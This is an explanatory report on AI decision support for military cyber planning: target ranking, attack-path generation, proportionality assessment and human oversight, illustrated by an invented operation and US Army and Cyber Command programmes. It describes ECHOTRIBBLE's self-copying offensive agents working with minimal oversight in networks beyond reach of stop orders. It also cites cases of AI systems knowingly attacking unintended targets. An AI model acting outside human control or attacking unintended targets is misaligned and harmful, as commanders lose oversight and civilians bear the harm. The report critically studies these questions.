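# AI decision support in military cyber planning: ranking targets, generating attack paths and assessing proportionality under human control

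## What does AI decision support do in military cyber planning?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and give people assessments, options or recommendations. Armed forces apply such systems to logistics, intelligence, medical care and the choice of targets. In cyber planning, the targets are computers, networks, accounts and data, and the software helps a staff decide which of them to act against, by what route, and at what risk to civilians. A person then accepts or rejects the output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) include this human decision in the definition they adopt for military use in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They add that most such military systems are still in research and development, though some are in the field. The fielded targeting tools they name, in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, serve physical operations.

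*AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute and written by Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, gives the clearest list of uses in cyber operations. Planners can use AI to analyse and prioritise possible targets, generate attack paths (sequences of steps through a network to a target), and simulate several complete courses of action for a commander to compare. They can also give it data on civilian-military interdependencies, such as how the loss of a military system would affect civilian services or the reverse, and use predictive models to assess whether an attack would be proportionate and feasible. The list is a good guide to what such tools could do, but it is weak evidence of what any cyber command uses today, because it comes from early-stage legal research and names no product.

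### Offensive operations and the layers of cyberspace

Offensive military cyber operations aim to manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's systems or data, while defensive ones preserve a force's ability to use its own networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), which sets out American doctrine, classifies missions by the intent of the authority that orders them rather than by technique. A team can therefore act inside a foreign network without the owner's permission and still be on a defensive mission, provided the purpose is to stop a threat that is under way or imminent. The doctrine also defines three of the offensive effects. Degrading a target means cutting its capacity by a stated percentage, disrupting it means removing all of its capacity for a limited time, and destroying it means removing all of its capacity beyond repair.

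Doctrine divides cyberspace into three layers. The physical layer is hardware: servers, routers, cables and satellites, each with a location and an owner. The logical layer is code and data, which can be harder to locate. One website may sit on servers in several places, and planners may know the network address of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others) without knowing what country it is in. The persona layer consists of the accounts, email addresses and aliases that stand for people, who may each have several or share one with a whole office.

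According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020), a cyber operation always works through the logical layer of cyberspace, even if it also affects the other two layers, so bombing a server room is not a cyber operation. Scholars have proposed models with five, seven and eight layers, but NATO's current doctrine keeps three (Vasilescu, 2026).

### The legal rules that a plan has to meet

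The strictest targeting rules in international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, apply only to "attacks". Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Soldiers use the word more loosely, and lawyers disagree over whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage meets the definition.

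When an operation is an attack, the principle of distinction requires the force to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct the attack only at military objectives. A computer that serves both an army and a town can be a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its loss offers a definite military advantage.

Proportionality forbids an attack that planners expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate, so they have to forecast both the harm and the advantage.

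The rules on precautions in attack require the people who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful.

### The targeting cycle, followed through one invented operation

The targeting cycle is the staff process that runs from the commander's objectives through target selection and execution to the assessment of results. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both divide it into six phases. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020), an academic study of cyber targeting, uses the same six. The operation described next is fictional.

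A coalition plans to cross a river in nine days. In the first phase of planning, its commander sets objectives and guidance. The enemy must be unable to move reserves by rail for the first 36 hours, but the railway must survive because civilians will need it afterwards. The staff will judge success by counting troop trains. This guidance goes into the targeting annex of the operation plan. Software does little at this stage beyond retrieving and summarising information, but all its later work depends on the guidance.

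The second phase is target development, which means identifying, analysing, vetting and ranking possible targets. Analysts treat military rail transport as a system and divide it into the army's train-booking server, the signalling network, the substations that power the track, and the accounts of the officers who order trains. This produces 340 candidates, and analysts use software to rank them because nobody can study that many in nine days. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff then checks the best candidates against the commander's guidance and the law. It puts the booking server on the joint target list, which holds validated targets. It puts one substation on the restricted list, which holds valid targets with conditions attached, because a hospital draws power from that substation. It puts the signalling network on the no-strike list because passenger trains depend on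 it.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, the staff match targets with means, and option generation begins. One course of action makes the booking server unavailable for 36 hours, another alters the train orders so that reserves arrive at the wrong yard, and a third bombs a rail bridge instead of attacking the network. Software can lay out attack paths for the two cyber options and show which steps rely on doubtful intelligence. NATO staffs also develop and compare courses of action in their general operations planning, then recommend one to the commander.

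Maathuis and colleagues also place the commander's proportionality assessment in the third phase. It draws on collateral damage estimation, the staff method for predicting incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects, which begins in the second phase. Suppose an interdependency model finds that the booking server shares storage with a grain distributor. The model can estimate how many deliveries would stop, but doctrine treats whether that harm is excessive as a separate question. NATO describes its estimation method as an aid to the commander's judgement that does not replace it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a separate proportionality analysis under the law of war even when estimated collateral effects are within policy limits.

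In the fourth phase, the commander decides to make the booking server unavailable, on condition that the operators can restore it within an hour. The approved, prioritised target list is a formal order to subordinate commands to engage. If nobody has changed the ranking along the way, one that was first used to sort an analyst's reading is now part of that order.

The fifth phase is detailed mission planning and execution. On the eighth day the unit checks the target again and finds that a pharmacy wholesaler has moved its ordering system onto the same storage, so the estimate is out of date. The duty to take precautions requires the staff to go back a step. The doctrine allows this, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the cycle as continuous and not rigidly sequential. The staff find a way to spare the wholesaler's data, the commander approves the change, and the operation goes ahead.

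In the sixth phase, assessment, analysts count trains, because an unreachable server is weak evidence of whether reserves moved. They also check on the grain and the medicines, and recommend whether to act again. Software can compare the forecast with the result, and records of these comparisons would be needed to train a later model.

### How this differs from planning an air strike

An analyst cannot look at the booking server the way they can look at the rail bridge. Pouw and Pijpers point out that digital targets often have no clear visual or physical link to their users or their function, that the function can change, and that proxies and similar tools hide who is behind an address. NATO's definition of positive identification has two components, function and location, and an analyst may have to infer both for a server on rented hardware.

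When planners target a bridge, they can see the road, even if it may carry civilian traffic. On a network, military, government, corporate and private users overlap, and planners may not see the links between them. Effects can spread down to dependent systems, sideways to peers or up to the systems above. NATO identifies this spread through logically connected systems as the key risk, and calls the methods for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations "nascent". For bombs, it uses an American method in which certified analysts base their estimates on the weapon, the location and what stands nearby. That method relies heavily on distance, which is of very little use on a network, where an attack may disable a machine on another continent and leave one in the next rack unaffected.

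Access to a target can also be lost. A cyber capability depends on assumptions about its target that may be as specific as a program's version or a device's serial number, and an ordinary software update by the enemy can make them false. An attack path therefore usually goes out of date faster than a flight plan, and a good one that a tool generated last week may no longer match the network. Access also takes time to develop, and access that lets a team read data may not be enough to create the effect the commander wants.

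Some cyber effects can be reversed, as the commander in the example required, which gives planners an option that bombs do not. But a force that uses a cyber capability may lose it, because the adversary can find the code, study it and reuse it.

Secrecy also limits the information a model can use to estimate civilian harm, because the model can't draw on details withheld from its operators. Allies that contribute offensive cyber tools to NATO operations keep control of them, and NATO's targeting staff may see few details beyond the minimum they need for a legal review.

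### Four kinds of planning software

The term "AI" covers technologies that fail in different ways. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military system will not always apply to another.

The oldest planning aids use rules that people write by hand. Decision-support systems of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees, and their builders gradually added specialist knowledge. A rule for the river crossing might flag a system for the lawyers if a hospital depends on it. Maathuis and colleagues built a more elaborate version with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "the civilian effect is high" to be partly true. Their model estimates the effects of a cyber operation and gives advice on proportionality. They designed it using real and invented operations, interviews and focus groups. It is a research prototype, and its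 test was very small, with four technical-military experts evaluating it on two cases. Lawyers can read hand-written rules and see why a target moved up or down, but the rules work poorly in situations their writers did not foresee.

In physical targeting, models trained on examples can recognise tanks and aircraft in images, video and radar. Cyber planners have much less training data because states conduct cyber operations in secret and, as Maathuis and colleagues observe, few datasets about them exist. A trained model may still be useful for parts of planning that produce plenty of data, such as working out what a server does from the traffic around it. There is much less reason to trust a model's estimate of how far the harm from an operation would spread, because hardly anyone has recorded the outcomes of past operations.

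Large language models, which are trained to produce text, are advertised by developers for writing briefings, draft reports and explanations, according to Wood and colleagues. Planning staffs write many such documents. A model could condense a target folder, draft three courses of action in the required format, or answer questions about either in plain English. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output instead of obvious failure. Such an error in a target folder would be hard to spot because it reads like the text around it.

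An AI agent uses other software to take a series of actions towards a goal. If told to find ways of delaying the trains, it could search the staff's intelligence databases, run a path generator, pass the results to an interdependency model, write up the options and start again when the data changed. Most such agents contain a language model and may also use trained models and hand-written rules. A single product can therefore combine all four technologies, but it is still worth asking which of them produced a given number.

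### Advice, execution and the place of the human

An advisory tool has no effect until a person acts on its output. An executive tool can itself carry out the action it selects. For weapons, the commonest test of full autonomy comes from a US Defense Department directive, which *Meaningful Human Command* quotes: whether a system (*Meaningful Human Command*, 2026)

 can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The same work treats autonomy as a spectrum, with no sharp line at which a system becomes autonomous. Pouw and Pijpers place decision support on the advisory side, since it does not execute attacks, and contrast it with malware that explores a network and adjusts its tactics without human input.

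AI agents can make advice harder to separate from action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count mapping an adversary's network as an operational action that needs its own mission authority. An agent that probes the enemy's network to fill a gap in its data is therefore no longer purely advisory, even if it gives the staff only a recommendation.

A tool has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The same executive tool can run either way, and the difference may be one setting. In cyberspace, a person on the loop has very little time to intervene, because effects can reach several countries within milliseconds, faster than an operator can read the screen.

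An advisory tool avoids that problem, but it can shape a decision without executing anything. If the staff have time to develop only twenty of the 340 candidates before the crossing, and they take the top twenty from the software's list, the other 320 are dropped without anyone looking at them. A shortlist strongly frames the decision, and Wood and colleagues warn of framing effects, in which the way a system presents options changes what people choose.

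Suppose the ranking gave heavy weight to ease of access and placed the booking server fourth. A military message server that carried the same train orders was harder to reach and ranked 31st. Targeting it posed less risk to civilians because it shared no storage with a grain distributor or a pharmacy wholesaler. A person was in the loop throughout, the commander approved every step of the operation, and the lawyers reviewed it, but none of them was shown the message server as an option.

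## Which tools are armed forces known to use, and who makes the decision?

The river crossing example was invented, and outsiders can't easily tell how closely it resembles the work of any real cyber command, because commands classify their operations. But they publish budget requests, tenders, conference speeches and articles by their press officers, and journalists have obtained a few internal documents. Most of this material describes what a tool is for, and very little describes how well it works.

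American sources name five relevant programmes. In the table, "in use" means a unit uses the tool for real work, "piloted" means the tool is on trial, "requested" means it depends on money the command has asked for, and "planned" means it has not yet been built.

| Programme | Public status | Intended work | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Cyber Operations (US Cyber Command) | Piloted; large expansion requested for fiscal 2027 | Target development, automated planning, dependency analysis | Advisory for planning; agents also sought |
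| GHOSTCREW (Army Cyber Command) | In use by the Army's account, scale unknown | Predicting attack paths in security tests | Advisory |
| Task Force Lexington's agents (Army Cyber Command) | Piloted on the Army's own network | Jobs of analysts and data engineers | Agents under supervision |
| Project Griffin (Army) | Planned; two awards due in October 2026 | Automatic defence of Army networks | Executive |
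| ECHOTRIBBLE (Army Cyber Command) | Planned; one bid chosen in October 2026 | Finding and neutralising targets | Executive |

None of these entries shows that a commander has used AI to choose a target in a real cyber operation. American forces do carry out cyber operations. Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, told senators in 2026 that the command was integrating them with other forces in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. But it is hard for outsiders to confirm even what an operation did. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that President Trump attributed power cuts during the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela to a cyberattack, while experts thought the visible physical attacks could explain them.

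### Cyber Command's budget for AI

The Pentagon has wanted planning software for cyber operations since at least 2012, when its research agency, DARPA, began Plan X. The project was meant to give staffs a map of the networks they were fighting over and let them plan operations on it. The work continued as Project IKE, which Cyber Command took over in 2021. The Pentagon's interest in automating parts of cyber planning therefore predates today's language models, but neither project is evidence of what planners use now.

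According to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*, the fiscal 2023 defence authorisation law required US Cyber Command to draw up a five-year AI roadmap, and the command set up an AI task force in 2024. Its first AI budget line, AI for Cyber Operations, was a $5 million request for fiscal 2026. It asked for $138 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, and expects the figure to fall to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030.

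The drop is odd for a technology that the command says it must have, and Breaking Defense reports no reason for it. Perhaps the first two years include set-up costs, or perhaps the command expects to pay for tools from other budgets after the pilots end. The budget line is small beside the roughly $20.5 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on all cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, according to the news site MeriTalk. That total may include other AI spending, so $138 million is a poor measure of how much AI the command uses.

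For offensive operations, the command wants to expand AI-enabled target development, automated planning and "mission dependency analysis", which correspond closely to the uses that Pouw and Pijpers list. The last term probably means working out which systems a mission cannot do without. In the example of the enemy's railway, this analysis would show that the troop trains depend on the booking server. It would identify the grain distributor only if somebody also checked who else relied on that server, and the term doesn't imply that anyone would.

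The command describes the benefits as more "operational throughput", a shorter targeting cycle and a larger number of options. It also asks for money for AI assurance, meaning checks that a system works as intended. Better estimates of civilian harm are not among the aims that Breaking Defense quotes. A staff could still use the time it saved to protect civilians. In the river crossing, a few spare days might have been enough for someone to look at the message server that the software ranked 31st. But the staff could also put through more operations with no extra scrutiny of each, which would count as success if judged by throughput.

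Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told a conference in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds" what the force can supply, Otto reports. Sutton wants the department to be "an AI-first organization", but she also warned of weakened guardrails and of data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from.

The fiscal 2027 money would pay to replicate the AI task force across the command, and for training and access to large language models at several classification levels. The command also plans to integrate AI agents and systems that retrieve documents for a language model to use in its answers. A planner could use either to prepare a target folder, but they are general-purpose tools, and budgeting for them does not show that anyone has tested them for that job.

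It is unclear what Congress has done with the request. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four House and Senate committees concerned had marked up the administration's spending proposal by August 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion in all, but this recommendation is not law, and the total does not show how much, if any, of the $138 million for the expansion is included. The $138 million is therefore a requested sum, not confirmed spending.

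### Many pilots and no clear centre

Cyber Command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025 and gave it to Brigadier General Reid Novotny. Ronzelle Green, previously head of research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, succeeded him in September 2026. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that current and former officials could not say where the centre of the command's AI work was. Pilot projects were scattered across the organisation, and one official said everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing.

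That official spoke anonymously and without authorisation, so the remark deserves some caution. But other anonymous sources told Matishak much the same, and said that Green's priorities should include pulling the efforts together. If they are right, the command may not have a full list of the AI tools its planners rely on. It would then be hard for any one office to say which tools had been used in targeting decisions.

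The models inside the tools may change too. Novotny told a reporter in April 2026 that the command was building infrastructure that would let operators switch between models from any vendor or country, even an open-source Chinese one, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. This protects the command if it loses access to a supplier, which was a concern at the time because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But a ranking tool that works well with one model may order the same 340 candidates differently with another, so the staff would have to test it again after each switch.

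People familiar with the plan expected the Pentagon to release a new cyber strategy, its first since 2023, in early September 2026, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. Sutton had promised a "clear and specific vision" for AI across the cyber force. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort, but did not describe them. In April, Sutton had told senators that the strategy's single objective was a more capable and lethal cyber force that could give the president a full range of options, according to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan*.

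Otto's account of Sutton's speech on 22 September does not mention a published strategy, and no report of its release had surfaced by early December. The Pentagon may have issued it quietly or may still be working on it. The previews cover priorities and organisation but do not specify who would have to approve a software-drafted plan.

### GHOSTCREW

GHOSTCREW is the named tool closest to the attack-path planning in the river crossing. It belongs to Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's offensive and defensive cyber operations. According to *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), it gives red teams AI simulations that predict attack paths and recommend what to do next. A red team plays the enemy against its own side to find weaknesses. As described, GHOSTCREW is an advisory tool, and it is also meant to give junior team members the benefit of experienced members' knowledge.

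Roman is the command's chief of public affairs, and in her article she quotes herself praising another of its AI products. She gives no user numbers, test results or error rate for GHOSTCREW. She reports that a prototype of PANOPTIC JUNCTION, a monitoring system, detected 87 per cent of malicious activity, but she gives no false-alarm rate. The figure is not meaningful without one, because a monitor that flagged everything would detect 100 per cent.

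Success with a red team would also be only partial evidence that such a tool could plan a real operation. After an exercise, the team can ask the network's owners whether a predicted path existed and correct the software if it did not, but planners facing an enemy network have no one to ask. The red team's records could still be valuable because they contain attack-path predictions that somebody has checked, which are rare. Roman reports no use of GHOSTCREW against an adversary.

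### Task Force Lexington and the governance board

Army Cyber Command has since moved from tools that make recommendations to agents that do jobs. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel. The team began with a handful of roles, including data engineers and exploitation analysts, and by October it had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team (a defensive unit) made up of agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents first work in an isolated test environment, where people watch and retrain them. Over time, the task force lets them into the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

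Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says that none of its agents has so far strayed, and credits a tight framework of limits. He says the command plans to loosen those limits gradually as the agents learn. The limits draw on human experience of operating, defending and attacking networks, so Eubank does not confine the approach to defence. However, the work DefenseScoop describes takes place on the Army's own network, with no sign of an agent choosing targets abroad.

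People watch an agent perform a routine task, and a governance board inside the command then decides whether the agent may continue without human intervention (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Roman mentioned an AI Governance Board in 2025, presumably the same body, which began by overseeing an automated document reviewer. It has moved on to a much harder kind of decision in little more than a year. Neither writer reports who sits on the board, whether its members include a lawyer, or how many successful runs it requires before an agent may work unsupervised.

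When a board approves an agent's work task by task, much depends on how each task is defined. Suppose the board lets an agent sort incoming reports about enemy servers, which sounds routine. If planners later take their target candidates from the top of the sorted pile, the agent has done the first screening in target development without the board considering whether it should. The commander would not see the candidates the agent ranked low, as happened with the message server. To prevent this, the board would have to ask who uses an agent's output, and ask again when the users change.

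Eubank told the same conference in October 2026 that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". That term implies that people approve each step, but Ceder describes a looser practice in which people watch the agents at work and each team of agents checks in with its human team every day. DefenseScoop similarly describes operators who check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task. An agent can take many actions between daily check-ins. Unless people also approve those actions one at a time, and neither Ceder nor DefenseScoop says they do, some of this supervision is closer to a human on the loop, or to an inspection after the event.

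That may be sensible for an agent that tidies logs on a friendly network. In a targeting decision, however, people are likely to take Eubank's phrase as a promise that a person approves every step. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control* (2026) describes the division of labour differently, with commanders deciding which operational risks the machines may handle. Under that description, a commander could delegate a whole class of actions in one decision and still be the person who decides.

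Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If both figures are calendar time, the agent is about ninety times faster. But Ceder's report does not describe the task or the quality of the result. It is also unclear whether the two days include human checking time, or whether the case was typical. The claim shows what the command's leader believes about the technology, but it would be a mistake to base a staffing plan on it.

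This makes human control harder, even if the true figure is much lower. Suppose that checking a piece of analysis properly takes a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it. The agent would deliver six months of work in two days, and checking it would take about eighteen. The command could hire more checkers, slow the agent down, or check less. If it checks less, reviewers will miss errors in the work they don't have time to read, however well people catch a system's mistakes in experiments.

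### Project Griffin and ECHOTRIBBLE

Under Project Griffin, the Army is also buying agents meant to take in data from its network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions. More than 100 companies or teams applied, and by mid-October 2026 the Army had narrowed the field to two and was about to announce the awards. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) worried that the agents could themselves be vulnerable and give an adversary who attacked them a way in.

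ECHOTRIBBLE goes further because its agents would work in an adversary's systems. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to possible contractors. The documents call for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to identify and neutralise targets. Written answers to contractors' questions describe the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and explain that neutralising a target can mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it.

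*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) supports some of this with public documents from the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with the command's technology centre. Stanciuc had not seen the leaked documents. According to the published requirements, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". It must also work in contested systems, cloud systems and air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Slides from a June meeting with industry show the software arriving on one laptop, finding other devices and making copies of itself adapted to them.

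The organisers received 65 white papers, heard presentations from five companies, and picked one bid on 8 October 2026. They have not named the winner, and the statement of work and contract were still to come at that point. The June slides gave a prototype delivery date of around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. Six months from the choice of a bid would be April 2027, so the November date is not evidence that a prototype exists.

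ECHOTRIBBLE would be an executive tool, as the term has been used so far, and not decision support. It is included here because it would take over decisions that planning software now prepares for people. The phrase "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" does not make clear how many. It could describe an agent that searches for a server a commander has already named, or one that decides for itself which machines count as targets. In the first case, the commander still selects the target and the agent chooses the route. In the second, the agent also does target development, and the ranking, vetting and no-strike lists of the ordinary cycle would have to be built into it in advance or left out.

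Critics object to both versions. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous" given how current systems fail. He cited cases of AI systems knowingly attacking unintended targets. Army officials reply that adversaries already use the technology against the United States and that it is too powerful not to use. That argument supports having agents of some kind, but it does not by itself explain why an offensive agent should need minimal oversight. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent inadvertent damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a secondhand summary of Biddle's article.

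### Whether the official assurances conflict with ECHOTRIBBLE

The best-known assurance about human control came from Novotny in April 2026, while he was still Cyber Command's chief AI officer. He told Axios that "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and then discover that something had been switched on by mistake. Six months later, a command under Cyber Command was choosing a company to build agents that need minimal human oversight, and its general told an audience in Washington that all work had a human in the loop.

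These statements are compatible if one reads them literally. Eubank spoke about work "right now", and ECHOTRIBBLE had no contract when he spoke. In the same remarks, he said that his headquarters was working out what agents should do on their own, so he did not promise that the arrangement would last. Novotny ruled out tools with no human in the loop, which still allows minimal oversight, and he said that the command was testing different levels of oversight. One could even read his sentence as a promise not to release a tool carelessly, which would leave room for releasing an autonomous one with care.

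ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements are much harder to reconcile with a human in the loop in the strict sense, because they call for minimal oversight and a strict loop requires a person to approve every action. The air-gapped systems add to the conflict, since an agent inside a network with no outside connection may be unable to ask for approval or receive an order to stop. The commander would then have to approve the mission before launch, with limits on where the agent may go and what it may do, and would learn the details afterwards.

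That change would matter in the river crossing, where the staff learned of the pharmacy wholesaler only on the eighth day. An agent released into a closed network on the sixth day would have had to detect the wholesaler's data by itself, determine that it changed the legal position, and hold back. The commander would have genuinely approved the agent's release, but on the basis of an estimate that no longer held.

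Novotny said existing military rules already address worries about civilian systems. If the command trained a model to hack an entire country, he said, it would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools, and would check that the model did what it was supposed to do. A command can give a model a list of hospitals. The wholesaler is a harder case because it would not be on the list, having become relevant only when it moved its data. Novotny's remarks in an interview also don't bind the command, and he has left the post. Whether any written limit on autonomy binds his successor is a question about safeguards and accountability.

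### Other armed forces

American budgets and tenders contain many details of American programmes but very little about those of other countries. Breaking Defense reports that Cyber Command asserts in its budget documents that China is investing heavily in AI, cloud computing and advanced analytics. This is a rival's assessment, made to support a funding request, and it identifies no Chinese tool for ranking targets or planning cyber operations.

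NATO researchers have worked on agents for years, but for cyber defense. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) reports on a workshop that a NATO research group held in 2017. The US Army's laboratory published the report with a disclaimer that its findings are not an official Army position. The report is evidence of early research interest, but not of what NATO's targeting staff use.

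Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in May 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors with the forces that can act on a target. It named an offensive cyber operation as one possible response, alongside a strike by an aircraft or a drone. The announcement covered the connections and the speed of decisions, but did not describe software that ranks cyber targets.

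The list by Pouw and Pijpers is no substitute for a statement by the Dutch armed forces about which tools they use. The use of the tools that Kahn and colleagues name in Gaza and Ukraine can show how people behave when software produces a list of physical targets for them, but it doesn't show that Israeli or Ukrainian cyber units work from such a list. Those units are secretive, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that they don't.

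## How does software rank cyber targets?

No armed force has published its method for ranking cyber targets, although US Cyber Command has asked for money to expand AI-enabled target development. Outsiders have to infer the method from doctrine, one South Korean research prototype, and tests of similar software in threat intelligence and physical targeting.

Analysts or software turn raw intelligence into a ranked list of targets in four steps. They link scattered records to one system, infer what that system does and who uses it, screen it for lawful status, and score and order the remaining candidates. Early errors are hard to see later because the scoring formula uses all its inputs as if they were correct. If each of the first three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, only about 73 per cent of candidates reach the formula without an error.

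### Linking records to one system

A planning staff might have a network address from intercepted traffic, a machine name from a captured document, and an old report that mentions "the rail server". Software compares names, dates and addresses to estimate how likely it is that all three describe the same machine. Physical targeting shows why automating this work is attractive. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, which drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. The retired Marine colonel who founded the project says that before such tools, people spent 97 per cent of their time assembling the data.

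The software can wrongly treat two systems as one. If an army contractor gives up a rented server and a clinic takes over the server's address, a model that gives too little weight to dates will attach the contractor's history to the clinic. Such misattribution is a constant risk because addresses and rented machines change users all the time.

It can also split one target into two records, leaving a warning in one file and the target data in another. Something similar happened before an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

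Staffs also have to decide what counts as one target. US Cyber Command slides obtained and published by the National Security Archive (2019) mention five categories (facility, individual, virtual, equipment and organisation) and a discussion about adding networks as a sixth. The choice matters for civilians because, in the river crossing, a target defined as the network would include the grain distributor, whereas one defined as the booking server would leave the distributor's data in a different record.

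### Inferring what the system does and who uses it

A trained model can infer a machine's function from the timing, volume and destinations of its traffic. The inference depends on the enemy's systems behaving like those in the training data, and on traffic being a good guide to a machine's purpose.

The closest known comparison is Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people. Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, say it combines phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. Civilians who flee a war also change residence often. A server could also fit a military profile for innocent reasons. For example, a server that is busiest before dawn, when troop trains load, may belong to a bakery chain.

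A language model that summarises reports for a target folder must distinguish what a report is about from what it merely mentions, and this is a weak point. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had three recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, extract hacking groups, software flaws and attack techniques from full-length reports on cyber incidents. The models found 81 to 99 per cent of the items they should have found, but only 3 to 34 per cent of what they extracted was correct.

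The models invented very little. About 66 per cent of the false items were background mentions, such as a group that the report named only for comparison, and just 1.2 per cent had no support in the text. Qian's scoring was strict, since the answer key listed only the main items in each report. Other language models classified the errors. Even so, the result should worry anyone who checks a summary by searching for its claims in the source. A search will find the name even if the report mentions it only as background, so the reader also has to read the surrounding paragraph.

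Models do better at the coarser task of choosing which reports deserve attention. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark based on threat analysts' daily work, found that models substantially reduced the workload but still struggled to catch relevant reports without also selecting irrelevant ones. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews the same benchmark and calls the models' sorting of 488 articles adequate. Performance fell when the models moved on to searching and drafting, and none of those tested met analysts' standards for complex attribution. A staff could therefore use such a model with some confidence to sort its reading, but with much less confidence to identify who owns a server.

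### Weighted scores

The most common way to turn judgements into a ranking is a weighted sum. Analysts score each candidate target on several criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results. The weights add up to 1.

This example compares two invented systems. A is a little like the booking server in the river crossing, valuable and fairly easy to reach but closely tied to civilian services. B is less valuable and slightly harder to reach, but few civilians depend on it. All scores are out of 10, and the weights follow the order of the criteria.

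| System | Military value | Feasibility | Freedom from civilian dependence | Total, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 4.5 + 2.1 + 0.6 = 7.2 and ranks first. Switching to the second set puts B first, even though the information about both systems is unchanged.

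The weights determine how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. One extra point of military value makes up for a loss of 2.5 points of freedom from civilian dependence under the first set (0.5 divided by 0.2), and one point under the second. The commander should decide how much civilian entanglement to accept for a given military gain, but a supplier that ships software with default weights has already made that choice.

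Some methods derive the weights from a person's judgements. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) ranks incoming aircraft for air defence on six criteria, including speed, range and intent. The decision-maker compares the criteria two at a time, which takes 15 judgements, and the method converts the answers into weights. This makes the weights traceable to somebody's judgement, though that judgement may be poor.

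A weighted sum is also valid only if the criteria do not overlap and the scores mean the same thing for every target on the list. If analysts raise a server's scores for both military value and feasibility because it is well connected, they count its connections twice.

Military value is the hardest criterion to define because it depends on what the commander wants. *Understanding and Assessment of Mission-Centric Key Cyber Terrains for joint Military Operations* (2021) lists purposes for acting against important enemy systems that include gaining information, diverting an enemy force and fixing one in place. Disabling a server may help fix a force in place, but the same server may be worth more left running as a source of information. A related criticism in the Cyber Command slides is that the joint targeting cycle is "optimized for lethal effects" and suits temporary ones less well. A staff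 that scores systems by how much their destruction would hurt the enemy may undervalue a server that the commander only needs offline for 36 hours.

### Why lawful status can't be one of the scores

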